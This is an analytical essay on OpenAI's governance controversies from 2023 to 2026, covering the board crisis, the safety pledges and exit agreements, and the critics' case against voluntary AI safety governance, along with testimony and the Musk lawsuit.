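# The OpenAI controversies of 2024 and the case against voluntary AI safety governance

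## OpenAI's voluntary safeguards and the events of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Over the following year OpenAI dissolved a prominent safety team, reportedly after failing to give it the computing power it had promised. The company also drew criticism for exit agreements that put departing employees' equity at risk, and several of its safety researchers left. Critics took these events as evidence that the public cannot rely on AI companies to govern their own safety.

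Judging that argument requires knowing which safeguards OpenAI had in place by the end of 2023 and who could have enforced them.

### What counts as voluntary

Voluntary safety governance means the safety rules, pledges and oversight bodies that a company adopts without being legally required to, and can change or drop itself. Lawyers often call it self-regulation, as Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) do in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*. Under legal regulation, a legislature or agency writes the rule, the company cannot repeal it, and an official or a court can punish a breach.

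Under ordinary corporate governance, as the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes it, shareholders in a typical American corporation elect the directors and enforce the directors' duties to them through votes and lawsuits. These duties are binding, but they mainly protect investors. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) add that when safety and profit conflict, the norm in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, favours financial returns, although the law leaves safety-minded managers considerable room to weigh social risks.

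Some of OpenAI's arrangements only partly fit the definition. The company chose to put a charity in control of its business, but charity law applied once it had done so.

### The nonprofit board

OpenAI adopted its unusual structure because donations did not cover the cost of compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. Investors accepted a cap on their returns of up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest investor, with a commitment that Lostri and colleagues put at more than $13 billion, much of it in credits for Microsoft's own cloud service.

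*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity, controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC, of which it was the only member. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of the partnership in which outsiders and employees had invested, and it managed another company in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The charity could thus direct the business without owning most of it. Aprill and colleagues infer from the charity's tax filings that its interest in the company part-owned by Microsoft was 50 percent or less. The investment documents stated that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, that the business might never make one, and that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". In its statement on Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) said that a majority of the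 board was independent and that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

The board itself was the first enforcer, since it could dismiss the chief executive. Outside the company, the Delaware attorney general had the most direct power to make the directors perform their duties and to protect the charity's assets. California's attorney general may have had authority over assets in that state. The Internal Revenue Service could require OpenAI to have a valid charitable purpose, though not necessarily the one it had declared. Ousted directors might have been able to sue the remaining ones, and a Delaware court could, in rare cases, authorise someone else to bring a claim. It was unclear whether anyone else had legal standing to sue. Aprill and colleagues also warned that depleted budgets would make it hard for regulators to intervene effectively.

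The directors could drop the safeguard, since they chose their own successors and could vote to alter the charity's purposes or dissolve it. Either change had to follow the bylaws and state nonprofit law, which typically means notifying charity regulators, and the existing assets would have stayed in charitable use whatever the board decided.

### The public pledges

OpenAI's pledges had no comparable legal backing. On 5 July 2023 the company announced its superalignment team in a web post, *Introducing Superalignment*. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The main method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI worried that people would be unable to do this for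 systems much smarter than themselves, and it wrote that it had no solution for controlling such a system.

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at very large scale. Ilya Sutskever, the cofounder, chief scientist and a board member, was to lead the work with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to the work over four years. It named no outside party to check that it kept this promise, and its managers could reassign the staff and the compute as they saw fit.

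Sixteen days later seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a joint set of promises through the US government. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. to test models with internal and external "red teams", people who try to make a system misbehave, on matters such as biological and cyber risk;
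2. to share information on risks with other companies and with governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, including the safety tests;
7. to prioritise research on societal risks, and to empower trust and safety teams;
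8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the frontier at the time, which the text illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2 and others. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The document creates no penalty and assigns no agency to check compliance. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, calls the commitments non-binding. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), from another law firm, is slightly more favorable, crediting them with "some measure of accountability" while binding rules moved through the legislative process. Any of the seven companies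 could abandon the commitments, though doing so would damage its reputation. The White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations.

The last and most detailed pledge was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December. It deals with catastrophic risk, which the company defined as harm on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars, or severe injury or death for many people. OpenAI promised to score its models in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes the ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. Each area has four levels, from low to critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that doubles the speed of a skilled attacker on key tasks rates as medium, while one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity across all software, without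 human help, rates as critical.

OpenAI promised to score each model twice, before and after adding protections. It would release only models that scored medium or lower after protections, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. It also promised to repeat the tests whenever the effective compute behind a model more than doubled, and to have independent auditors review the results.

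OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests and reported monthly. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, weighed the evidence and made recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decision. The board automatically received the paperwork and could reverse the decision. But the company's leadership appointed the advisory group and its chair, in consultation with the board, and could act without the group, which OpenAI explicitly said had no power to "filibuster".

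Enforcement therefore rested with the board and nobody outside the company. As with other decisions, the chief executive could approve changes to the framework unless the board objected. OpenAI called the framework a "living document" and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version, *Preparedness Framework*, still let leadership approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversaw those decisions.

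### Staff who could raise the alarm

The remaining safeguard was OpenAI's safety staff. By the end of 2023 they worked in several teams, including superalignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems, and the company's procedures relied on them to speak up. Under the framework, the Preparedness team could demand an urgent review of a fast-growing risk, and any team could argue for changing the rules. Safety staff also saw unreleased models long before outsiders did.

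OpenAI's employees had inside access but little formal power. They could argue internally, go to the board, resign or speak in public, but they could not compel management to act. Management decided whom to hire, what employees worked on and whether their teams continued to exist. OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline only in March 2024.

OpenAI also gave its employees equity, a share in the value of the business, as technology start-ups commonly do. Employees usually earn this equity in instalments over several years. The part they have already earned is called vested equity, and they normally expect to keep it when they leave. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $80 billion to $90 billion in late 2023, so the exit terms that surfaced in 2024 mattered greatly to staff, whose equity could be worth a lot of money.

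### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2024

- 17 November 2023: The board removed Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", a ground whose meaning people still dispute. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Greg Brockman lost the board chair and then resigned from the company.
- 18 to 21 November 2023: Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation, and Sutskever, who had backed the removal, signed it too.
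- 21 November 2023: OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman late that night, as Confino (2023) reported in *Larry Summers … just joined OpenAI's board*. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, became chair, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.
- 29 November 2023: Altman formally returned under a three-member board of Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to stay on from the old board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, Fortune (2023) reported.
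- 8 December 2023: OpenAI named the law firm WilmerHale to review the events behind the removal.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework.
- 8 March 2024: The review ended and Altman rejoined the board, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). In OpenAI's summary, which BusinessLIVE's *OpenAI board backs return of Sam Altman* (2024) quotes, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI announced new governance guidelines and the whistleblower hotline alongside the result.
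- Mid-May 2024: Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team. In the same month the terms of the company's exit agreements became public.
- 21 May 2024: Fortune (2024) reported, on the word of half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team's work, that the team had never received the promised compute.
- 28 May 2024: News broke of a new safety body with Altman among its leaders, weeks after the old team had gone, as Morris (2024) recounted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. This was the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose work, by the later account of OpenAI (2025), includes oversight of major model releases.
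- 4 June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter asking for a protected right to warn the public about risks.
- 17 September 2024: Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, and a former OpenAI researcher testified before a US Senate subcommittee.
- Late September 2024: Reports emerged of a plan to take control of the business away from the nonprofit board, a story that Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* later retold. Some reports gave Altman a 7 percent stake, a figure he called "ludicrous". Microsoft had by then given up its observer seat.
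- 27 December 2024: OpenAI (2024) set out its case for a new structure, in which the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

In 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI changed the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the arrangement in force since 28 October 2025 lets the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoint the directors of the for-profit company and replace them at any time. The foundation owns 26 percent of the company's shares, and ordinary stock has replaced the capped returns.

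## How critics joined the events into one argument

Critics built the case against voluntary governance between November 2023 and June 2025, but they did not all reach the same conclusion. Some argued that OpenAI gave safety less weight than it had publicly promised. Others argued that the public cannot rely on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to govern safety voluntarily. Either claim could be true without the other, since OpenAI could have broken its safety promises while its rivals kept theirs, or the reverse.

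### A verdict from the board crisis alone

Lostri and colleagues published their claim about the industry on 28 November 2023, before any of the events of 2024 and the day before Altman formally returned. The public did not yet know about the exit agreements, and the superalignment team was less than five months old. Lostri and colleagues relied mainly on the board's defeat to conclude that meaningful self-regulation, "especially through clever corporate forms, is a chimera".

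Lostri and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's directors had decided Altman was not serving the mission of cautious research, and used their strongest power by dismissing him. If Altman had taken the job Microsoft offered him, he would have moved from a company with some checks on his plans to one that would have encouraged him to release models as fast as possible. The directors gave way when faced with that prospect and the staff revolt. On this account, the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if he can continue the same work elsewhere with more funding.

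Lostri and colleagues used incentives to extend the argument from OpenAI to other companies. A developer that values both safety and sales must repeatedly choose between them, and they expected commercial pressure to win in the long run because a company has no credible way to commit itself to moving slowly. They also argued that skilled staff would prefer a secure job to one at a company whose directors might destroy it for the sake of the mission, and that investors might follow the staff elsewhere. They cited cybersecurity as a precedent. The US government had encouraged software makers to follow voluntary frameworks for decades, and Lostri and colleagues reported a wide consensus that this had failed, since slowing down to make products secure was not profitable.

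The argument relies more on incentives and the cybersecurity precedent than on the events at OpenAI. Lostri and colleagues admitted that they did not know what had triggered the dismissal, though they treated it as a dispute about caution. If the directors had acted for some other reason, the episode would still be good evidence that they could not make a dismissal last, but weak evidence that profit had prevailed over safety. Lostri and colleagues also left open whether regulation was the right policy overall, concluding only that if society decides AI needs regulating, it cannot leave the job to the companies.

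### What May 2024 added

The news site Vox quickly connected the resignations of Sutskever and Leike to the board crisis. In its article *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, Samuel counted at least five other safety-minded employees who had resigned or lost their jobs since November. People familiar with the company told Samuel that such employees had gradually lost faith in Altman. Few would say so publicly, partly because departing staff would lose their equity unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

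Kelsey Piper, also writing for Vox, had seen the agreement and reported its terms. It barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

Before Piper's report, outsiders could reasonably take the lack of public complaints from former staff as a mild sign that nothing much was wrong. Once people knew that speaking could cost a former employee millions of dollars, the silence was hardly evidence of anything. A follow-up, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, drew on leaked documents. According to Gizmodo, Altman and other executives had reportedly signed some of the equity provisions, which let critics trace the terms to senior management. Altman said he had not known about the provisions.

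Leike gave a different reason for leaving than Samuel's sources did. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collected the news as it came in, reproduces his statement that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities". Distrust of Altman and disagreement about priorities can go together, but they have different implications for other companies. A company with a more trusted chief executive would not have the problem Samuel's sources described, though it might still have the one Leike described if commercial pressure was setting the priorities.

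### Salib's argument by elimination

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, used the departures to reinterpret the board crisis. He wrote that an observer in November 2023 could have read the fight as ordinary corporate politics, with directors resenting a powerful founder. The departures made that harder to believe. OpenAI was arguably the best workplace in the world for a researcher who feared advanced AI, because it had the best models to study, plenty of money and talent, and a position from which to raise the alarm. Salib reasoned that such researchers would give this up only if the company had abandoned its commitment to safety work.

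He then considered other explanations:

- OpenAI no longer needed the team, because it had solved the problem or had learned that its systems would never be powerful enough to threaten the world. Salib replied that Sutskever and Leike could then have moved to similarly well-paid work on making AI more capable, without leaving OpenAI.
- People inside the company had come to disagree, reasonably, about how dangerous AGI would be. Salib thought it "wildly irresponsible" to disband the team ten months after launching it, however much the company had learned in between.
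- OpenAI had never meant its warnings about extinction. Salib found this implausible, since companies with dangerous products usually play the danger down.

The explanation he was left with was that OpenAI had abandoned public safety in favour of profit.

Salib's argument is only as strong as his list of alternative explanations, which has gaps. He addresses reasonable disagreement but does not rule it out, because a company that sincerely changed its mind about the risk and closed the team too early would have been reckless without trading safety for profit. He also did not consider that Sutskever, who had backed Altman's removal, might have found his position untenable whatever the company's safety policy was. As Nolan (2025) notes in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Leike went to Anthropic, a rival developer of advanced models, so he gave up less than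 Salib supposes.

Salib also cited the compute pledge, but described it as a promise of 20 percent of the company's computing resources. The actual pledge covered only 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so his version overstates it by more as the company adds data centres. His evidence that the compute had fallen short was Leike's complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune's report on the undelivered compute, published the previous day, gave later critics a firmer basis for saying that OpenAI had broken its word.

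Salib's conclusion was about OpenAI. He mentioned that its competitors were racing too, but offered no evidence about their safeguards. He ended by warning that OpenAI might be starting to "act like a normal company". He was assuming that normal companies put profit ahead of public safety, which is close to what critics would have to show to make the case against the whole industry.

### The move to the whole industry

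Four days later, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman argued against AI self-governance in general. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that when they joined the board, McCauley in 2018 and Toner in 2021, they were cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could become a blueprint for responsible AI development. Their experience had persuaded them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to start building effective regulation at once, a firmer recommendation than Lostri and colleagues had made.

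Toner and McCauley also argued that if any company could have governed itself successfully while building advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI, citing its nonprofit origins, its mission and the nonprofit's continued control over the business. This premise lets a reader generalise from one company. Political scientists call the case in which a policy had the best chance of working a most-likely case, and failure there counts more heavily against the policy. A defender of voluntary governance could otherwise reply that OpenAI designed its safeguards badly and that another company would do better, but anyone who accepts the premise has to explain why companies with weaker protections against commercial pressure should succeed where OpenAI failed. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they wanted more caution, is an obvious alternative candidate for the most-likely case.

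As former directors, Toner and McCauley had seen the board's limits firsthand, but they had also lost the dispute they were describing. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replying for the new board, rejected their account of events. Neither the former directors' involvement nor the board's reply settles whether Toner and McCauley were right about the industry, because that part of their article was an inference about incentives that required no inside knowledge.

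On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of them also at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

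The signatories addressed AI companies in general and named OpenAI only in their list of affiliations. They argued that companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change this. In their view, until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent employees from doing so. Ordinary whistleblower law offers limited help because it focuses on illegal conduct, and no law yet covers many of the risks they described.

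They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same bodies or in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
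4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first demand closely matches the OpenAI exit terms that Piper had revealed less than three weeks earlier. The signatories mentioned a history of retaliation in the rest of the industry but described no cases.

All four demands are themselves voluntary commitments, sought from companies that the signatories did not trust to keep their promises. The signatories presented employee disclosure as a stopgap while there was no effective government oversight. A promise not to silence people is also easier to check than a promise to provide compute, because a former employee whom the company tried to silence would know that it had broken the promise.

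Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for dramatic allegations from the letter's signatories would probably be disappointed. In the accompanying press coverage, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped organise the letter, made one specific complaint, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first but later withdrew the denial, according to a 2024 letter from U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan.

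Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges came with so little evidence. That is possible, but it wouldn't show that the charges were true, because an employee who knows of no serious danger can sound as vague in public as one who is barred from discussing it.

### Repetition and compilation

In July, five U.S. senators (U.S. Senate, 2024) asked Altman about the 20 percent pledge, the non-disparagement agreements and the White House commitments, citing Vox and Fortune among their sources. In their August U.S. Senate letter, Warren and Trahan linked the board crisis, the exit terms and Leike's resignation. They also attributed to the open letter a statement of lost confidence in OpenAI that the open letter does not contain.

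Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the largest compilation, *The OpenAI Files* (2025), on 18 June 2025. Tyler Johnston, the executive director of the Midas Project, spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and a month working it into a report, according to Field's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The report is more than 50 pages long and has four headings: restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. It draws on more than 200 sources, according to the publishers' press release, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

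Much of this material was already public, as Nolan pointed out. The public material included Piper's description of the exit terms, Leike's criticism on leaving, corporate disclosures, legal complaints and social media posts. The newer items included remarks by Murati and Sutskever, which The Atlantic had reported a month earlier, that they did not want Altman leading the way to AGI. The two groups said they had received no money or help from Elon Musk or any of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI declined to comment to Field.

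Johnston told Field that this was an "archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions. But Sacha Haworth, who runs one of his partner organizations, the Tech Oversight Project, accused Altman in the press release of repeatedly lying to board members and refusing to invest in product safety.

Gathering scattered reports in one place makes a pattern easier to see. But the compilers set out to collect documented concerns, so readers cannot tell from the collection how often OpenAI kept its promises. Some of the sources also cover the same events, so the collection does not contain 200 independent accounts.

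*The OpenAI Files* mostly supports the claim about OpenAI in particular. It describes the restructuring in general terms, as "a natural experiment in what happens when idealism collides with economic forces", but it doesn't include the comparison a natural experiment normally needs, such as a second company that faced the same forces with different safeguards. Its remedies are also mainly for OpenAI: keeping the cap on investors' profits, putting the mission first and creating robust oversight of past commitments. It says that OpenAI could one day meet the standards it calls for if the company made serious changes. Someone who believed that no frontier developer could govern itself would have little reason to hope for that without outside regulation.

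Journalists were still grouping the same events in 2026, when Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that covered the board changes, the inquiry into Altman's conduct and the shortfall in the superalignment team's compute.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the critics' points form a cumulative case, an argument in which several pieces of evidence jointly support a conclusion although none would settle it alone. It has five premises:

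1. The board could not restrain the chief executive. The directors dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.
2. OpenAI did not keep a measurable safety pledge. It reportedly never gave the superalignment team the promised compute.
3. OpenAI's contracts discouraged insiders from saying so. Former employees who criticised the company risked their vested equity.
4. Well-informed insiders lost confidence and left. By August 2024, according to an estimate by Kokotajlo that Fortune (2024) reported, nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of AI were gone.
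5. OpenAI was the company most likely to succeed at governing itself. If it failed, companies with weaker safeguards will probably fail too.

The first four premises describe OpenAI and support the company claim. The fifth compares OpenAI with other companies, and critics need it or an equivalent premise to infer the industry claim from OpenAI's record.

The premises about OpenAI support the claim about the company in different ways. The broken pledge is the most direct evidence because it shows a difference between what the company promised and what it did. The departures are testimony, and their value depends on what the people who left knew and why they left. The exit agreements are evidence of how the company treated criticism, but they are also a reason to expect too little evidence of other kinds.

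The board's defeat is different again. A chief executive whom nobody can remove might still keep all his promises, so the defeat bears more directly on whether the public can rely on voluntary safeguards. A safeguard that works only while the person it restrains cooperates is unreliable even when he behaves well. Lostri and colleagues could therefore argue for the industry claim without showing that OpenAI had broken any safety promise.

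### Incentives or the most-likely case

Critics gave two reasons for applying their conclusions about OpenAI to other companies. Lostri and colleagues and the signatories of the open letter pointed to incentives that all frontier developers share. Toner and McCauley cited the same incentives and added that OpenAI was the company most likely to govern itself successfully. Salib and the Vox reporters focused on OpenAI, and *The OpenAI Files* mostly did too.

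If the argument rests on incentives, the cause of the trouble at OpenAI matters. Commercial pressure affects every company that needs billions of dollars for compute, but Samuel's sources blamed a loss of trust in Altman, a problem particular to OpenAI. A critic could still argue from the personal explanation that voluntary governance is unreliable if it depends on having the right chief executive and nobody can remove the wrong one. A company could answer that argument by giving an independent board real power to remove its leader. That would be a weaker answer to the argument from commercial pressure, because the directors would face the same pressure.

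The critics' claims also differed in strength. Lostri and colleagues wrote that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves was "not a realistic option". The signatories of the open letter said only that the companies could not "all be relied upon" to share information about risks voluntarily. This weaker claim does not depend on OpenAI being the most-likely case, since one unreliable frontier developer is enough to make it true. The weaker claim may also justify some regulation if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, but it gives no reason to distrust any particular company other than the one that failed.

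The most-likely-case argument supports a stronger conclusion, but evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were weak makes it harder to believe that OpenAI had the best chance of success. The board could not enforce its dismissal of the chief executive, and no outsider could check whether the company kept its pledge. A defender of voluntary governance can reply that these seem to be flaws of a weak design and that a better one remains untried. Toner and McCauley's best answer is that the weaknesses became obvious only under pressure. In 2019, a nonprofit that legally controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive looked like stronger protection than an ordinary company had.

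## The board crisis as evidence of failed oversight

People have drawn three conclusions from the failed removal of Altman: that the directors had good cause to dismiss him, that safety was at stake, and that the board lacked the power to make its decision last. The critics' first premise, that the board could not restrain the chief executive, depends only on the third. The other two affect how much the board's weakness mattered. If Altman had given the directors no reason to distrust him, their defeat did the public little harm on that occasion.

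### The directors' case against Altman

In its public statement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Toner gave several in May 2024, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes her at length in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. She said that Altman had withheld information and sometimes lied outright, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. (She presumably meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also had seats.) She said he had repeatedly misinformed the board about the company's few formal safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper that discussed OpenAI.

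Sutskever prepared the longest written case against Altman. He described it under oath on 1 October 2025, in testimony later posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. After he talked to the independent directors (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) about Altman, they asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

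Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer showed that he had checked very little of this. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Relying on her account, he had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, whom Sutskever never asked. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him, according to Tech Brew. Sutskever also accused Altman of lying to Murati in a dispute involving GPT-4 Turbo and the company's internal safety review board. He admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it. His earlier belief that he knew had rested on second-hand information.

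Sutskever also said he thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to have published her paper while she was a director, and that at one point he supported removing her from the board.

These admissions weaken the individual charges more than the general one. Sutskever said no when asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

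The New Yorker added a second set of documents in April 2026. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, had obtained Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic. Amodei concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". His notes cover earlier disputes, including one over a clause in the 2019 Microsoft deal, so they do not depend on Murati's screenshots. However, Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the reporters' own assessment that neither collection contains a single piece of conclusive evidence. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

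Outsiders will find it hard to assess an accumulation of incidents like these. Making contradictory promises to two colleagues once is ordinary bad management, and a board would be foolish to dismiss a successful chief executive over it. Dozens of such incidents could reasonably destroy a board's trust, but only if most of them happened as described.

### Sworn evidence and a verdict about timing

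The people closest to the events gave evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought in 2024 and that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk, who had cofounded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit $150 billion.

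Murati's recorded testimony matters most on the question of cause, because she described firsthand what Sutskever had only passed on. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". When a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", according to a reporter's notes that Futurism reproduces. She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against each other. Her testimony supports the core of Sutskever's memo, but the two are not independent sources, since she supplied most of the memo's material.

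Toner and McCauley testified by video. Toner said the decision had "no one single cause". In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, and said the process began when Sutskever confided in her. McCauley also spoke of lies and resistance to oversight, and said senior leaders had brought complaints to the board. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her as saying the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

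Altman denied being dishonest. According to the Daily Journal, he said under cross-examination that he doubted a lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal.

Nearly everyone involved had something to gain or lose. Musk, who was trying to prove that Altman was untrustworthy, owns a rival AI developer, xAI. Sutskever also runs a competitor, but he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. He had also said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony could have led OpenAI to lose its chief executive, so it went against his financial interest, which makes it somewhat more believable.

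The verdict settled none of this. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue, and they did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

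The legal questions in Musk's lawsuit were whether the founders had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. The events of November 2023 were only background, so OpenAI's win does not show that Altman was candid with his board, and a win for Musk on the merits would not have shown that the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

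### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board had already commissioned WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It also faulted the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, conducting a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns.

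The summary is more favorable to the old board than OpenAI's use of it suggests. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him, but the board could still have had good reason to do so. O'Brien and Hadero reported that Taylor also told reporters the review had found the directors acted in good faith.

But the summary gives the old board less support than its defenders suggest. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had stated their real reasons, but not that Altman had misled them. Marcus argues that because OpenAI never denied that trust had broken down, Altman's actions must have played some part in it. That is plausible, but the summary assigns no blame, and directors can also lose trust in someone because of inaccurate reports from his colleagues.

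In March 2024, OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) carried an account saying that the lawyers investigating the ouster had submitted their report and that OpenAI had released only a summary. Two years later, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the inquiry had never produced a written report. thezvi quotes the magazine's follow-up, in which Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the reporters that another investigation might be necessary because of doubts about the review.

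The scope of the review is also disputed. thezvi reads the New Yorker as describing an inquiry into a few narrow questions of possible criminality. According to the published summary, WilmerHale examined the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, along with others it identified itself. Without a written report, outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate.

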